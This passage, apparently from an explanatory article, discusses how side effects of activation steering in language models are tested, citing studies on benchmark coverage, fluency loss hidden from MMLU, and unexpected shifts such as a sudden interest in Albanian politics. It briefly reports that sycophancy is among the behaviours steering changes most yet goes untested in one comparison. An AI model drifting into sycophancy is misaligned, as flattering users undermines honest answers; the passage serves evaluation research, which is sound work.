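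Each behavior on the list needs test prompts where it could appear. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tracks 67 behaviors across six sets of prompts, from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones. General ability tests contain few such prompts. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that even a collapse in the quality of a model's writing often does not show up in MMLU scores.

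A longer list can still omit the behavior that matters. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on 15 measures, including fluency, mathematics, refusal, social bias and truthfulness. Every activation-steering method that produced more of the wanted behavior than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall. But none of the 15 measures tests for sycophancy, which belongs to the group of behaviors that changed most in SteeringSafety. Other changes are too unexpected to list in advance, such as a sudden interest in Albanian politics, which took an open-ended search to find. Once someone finds such a change, developers can add a test for it before the next edit.
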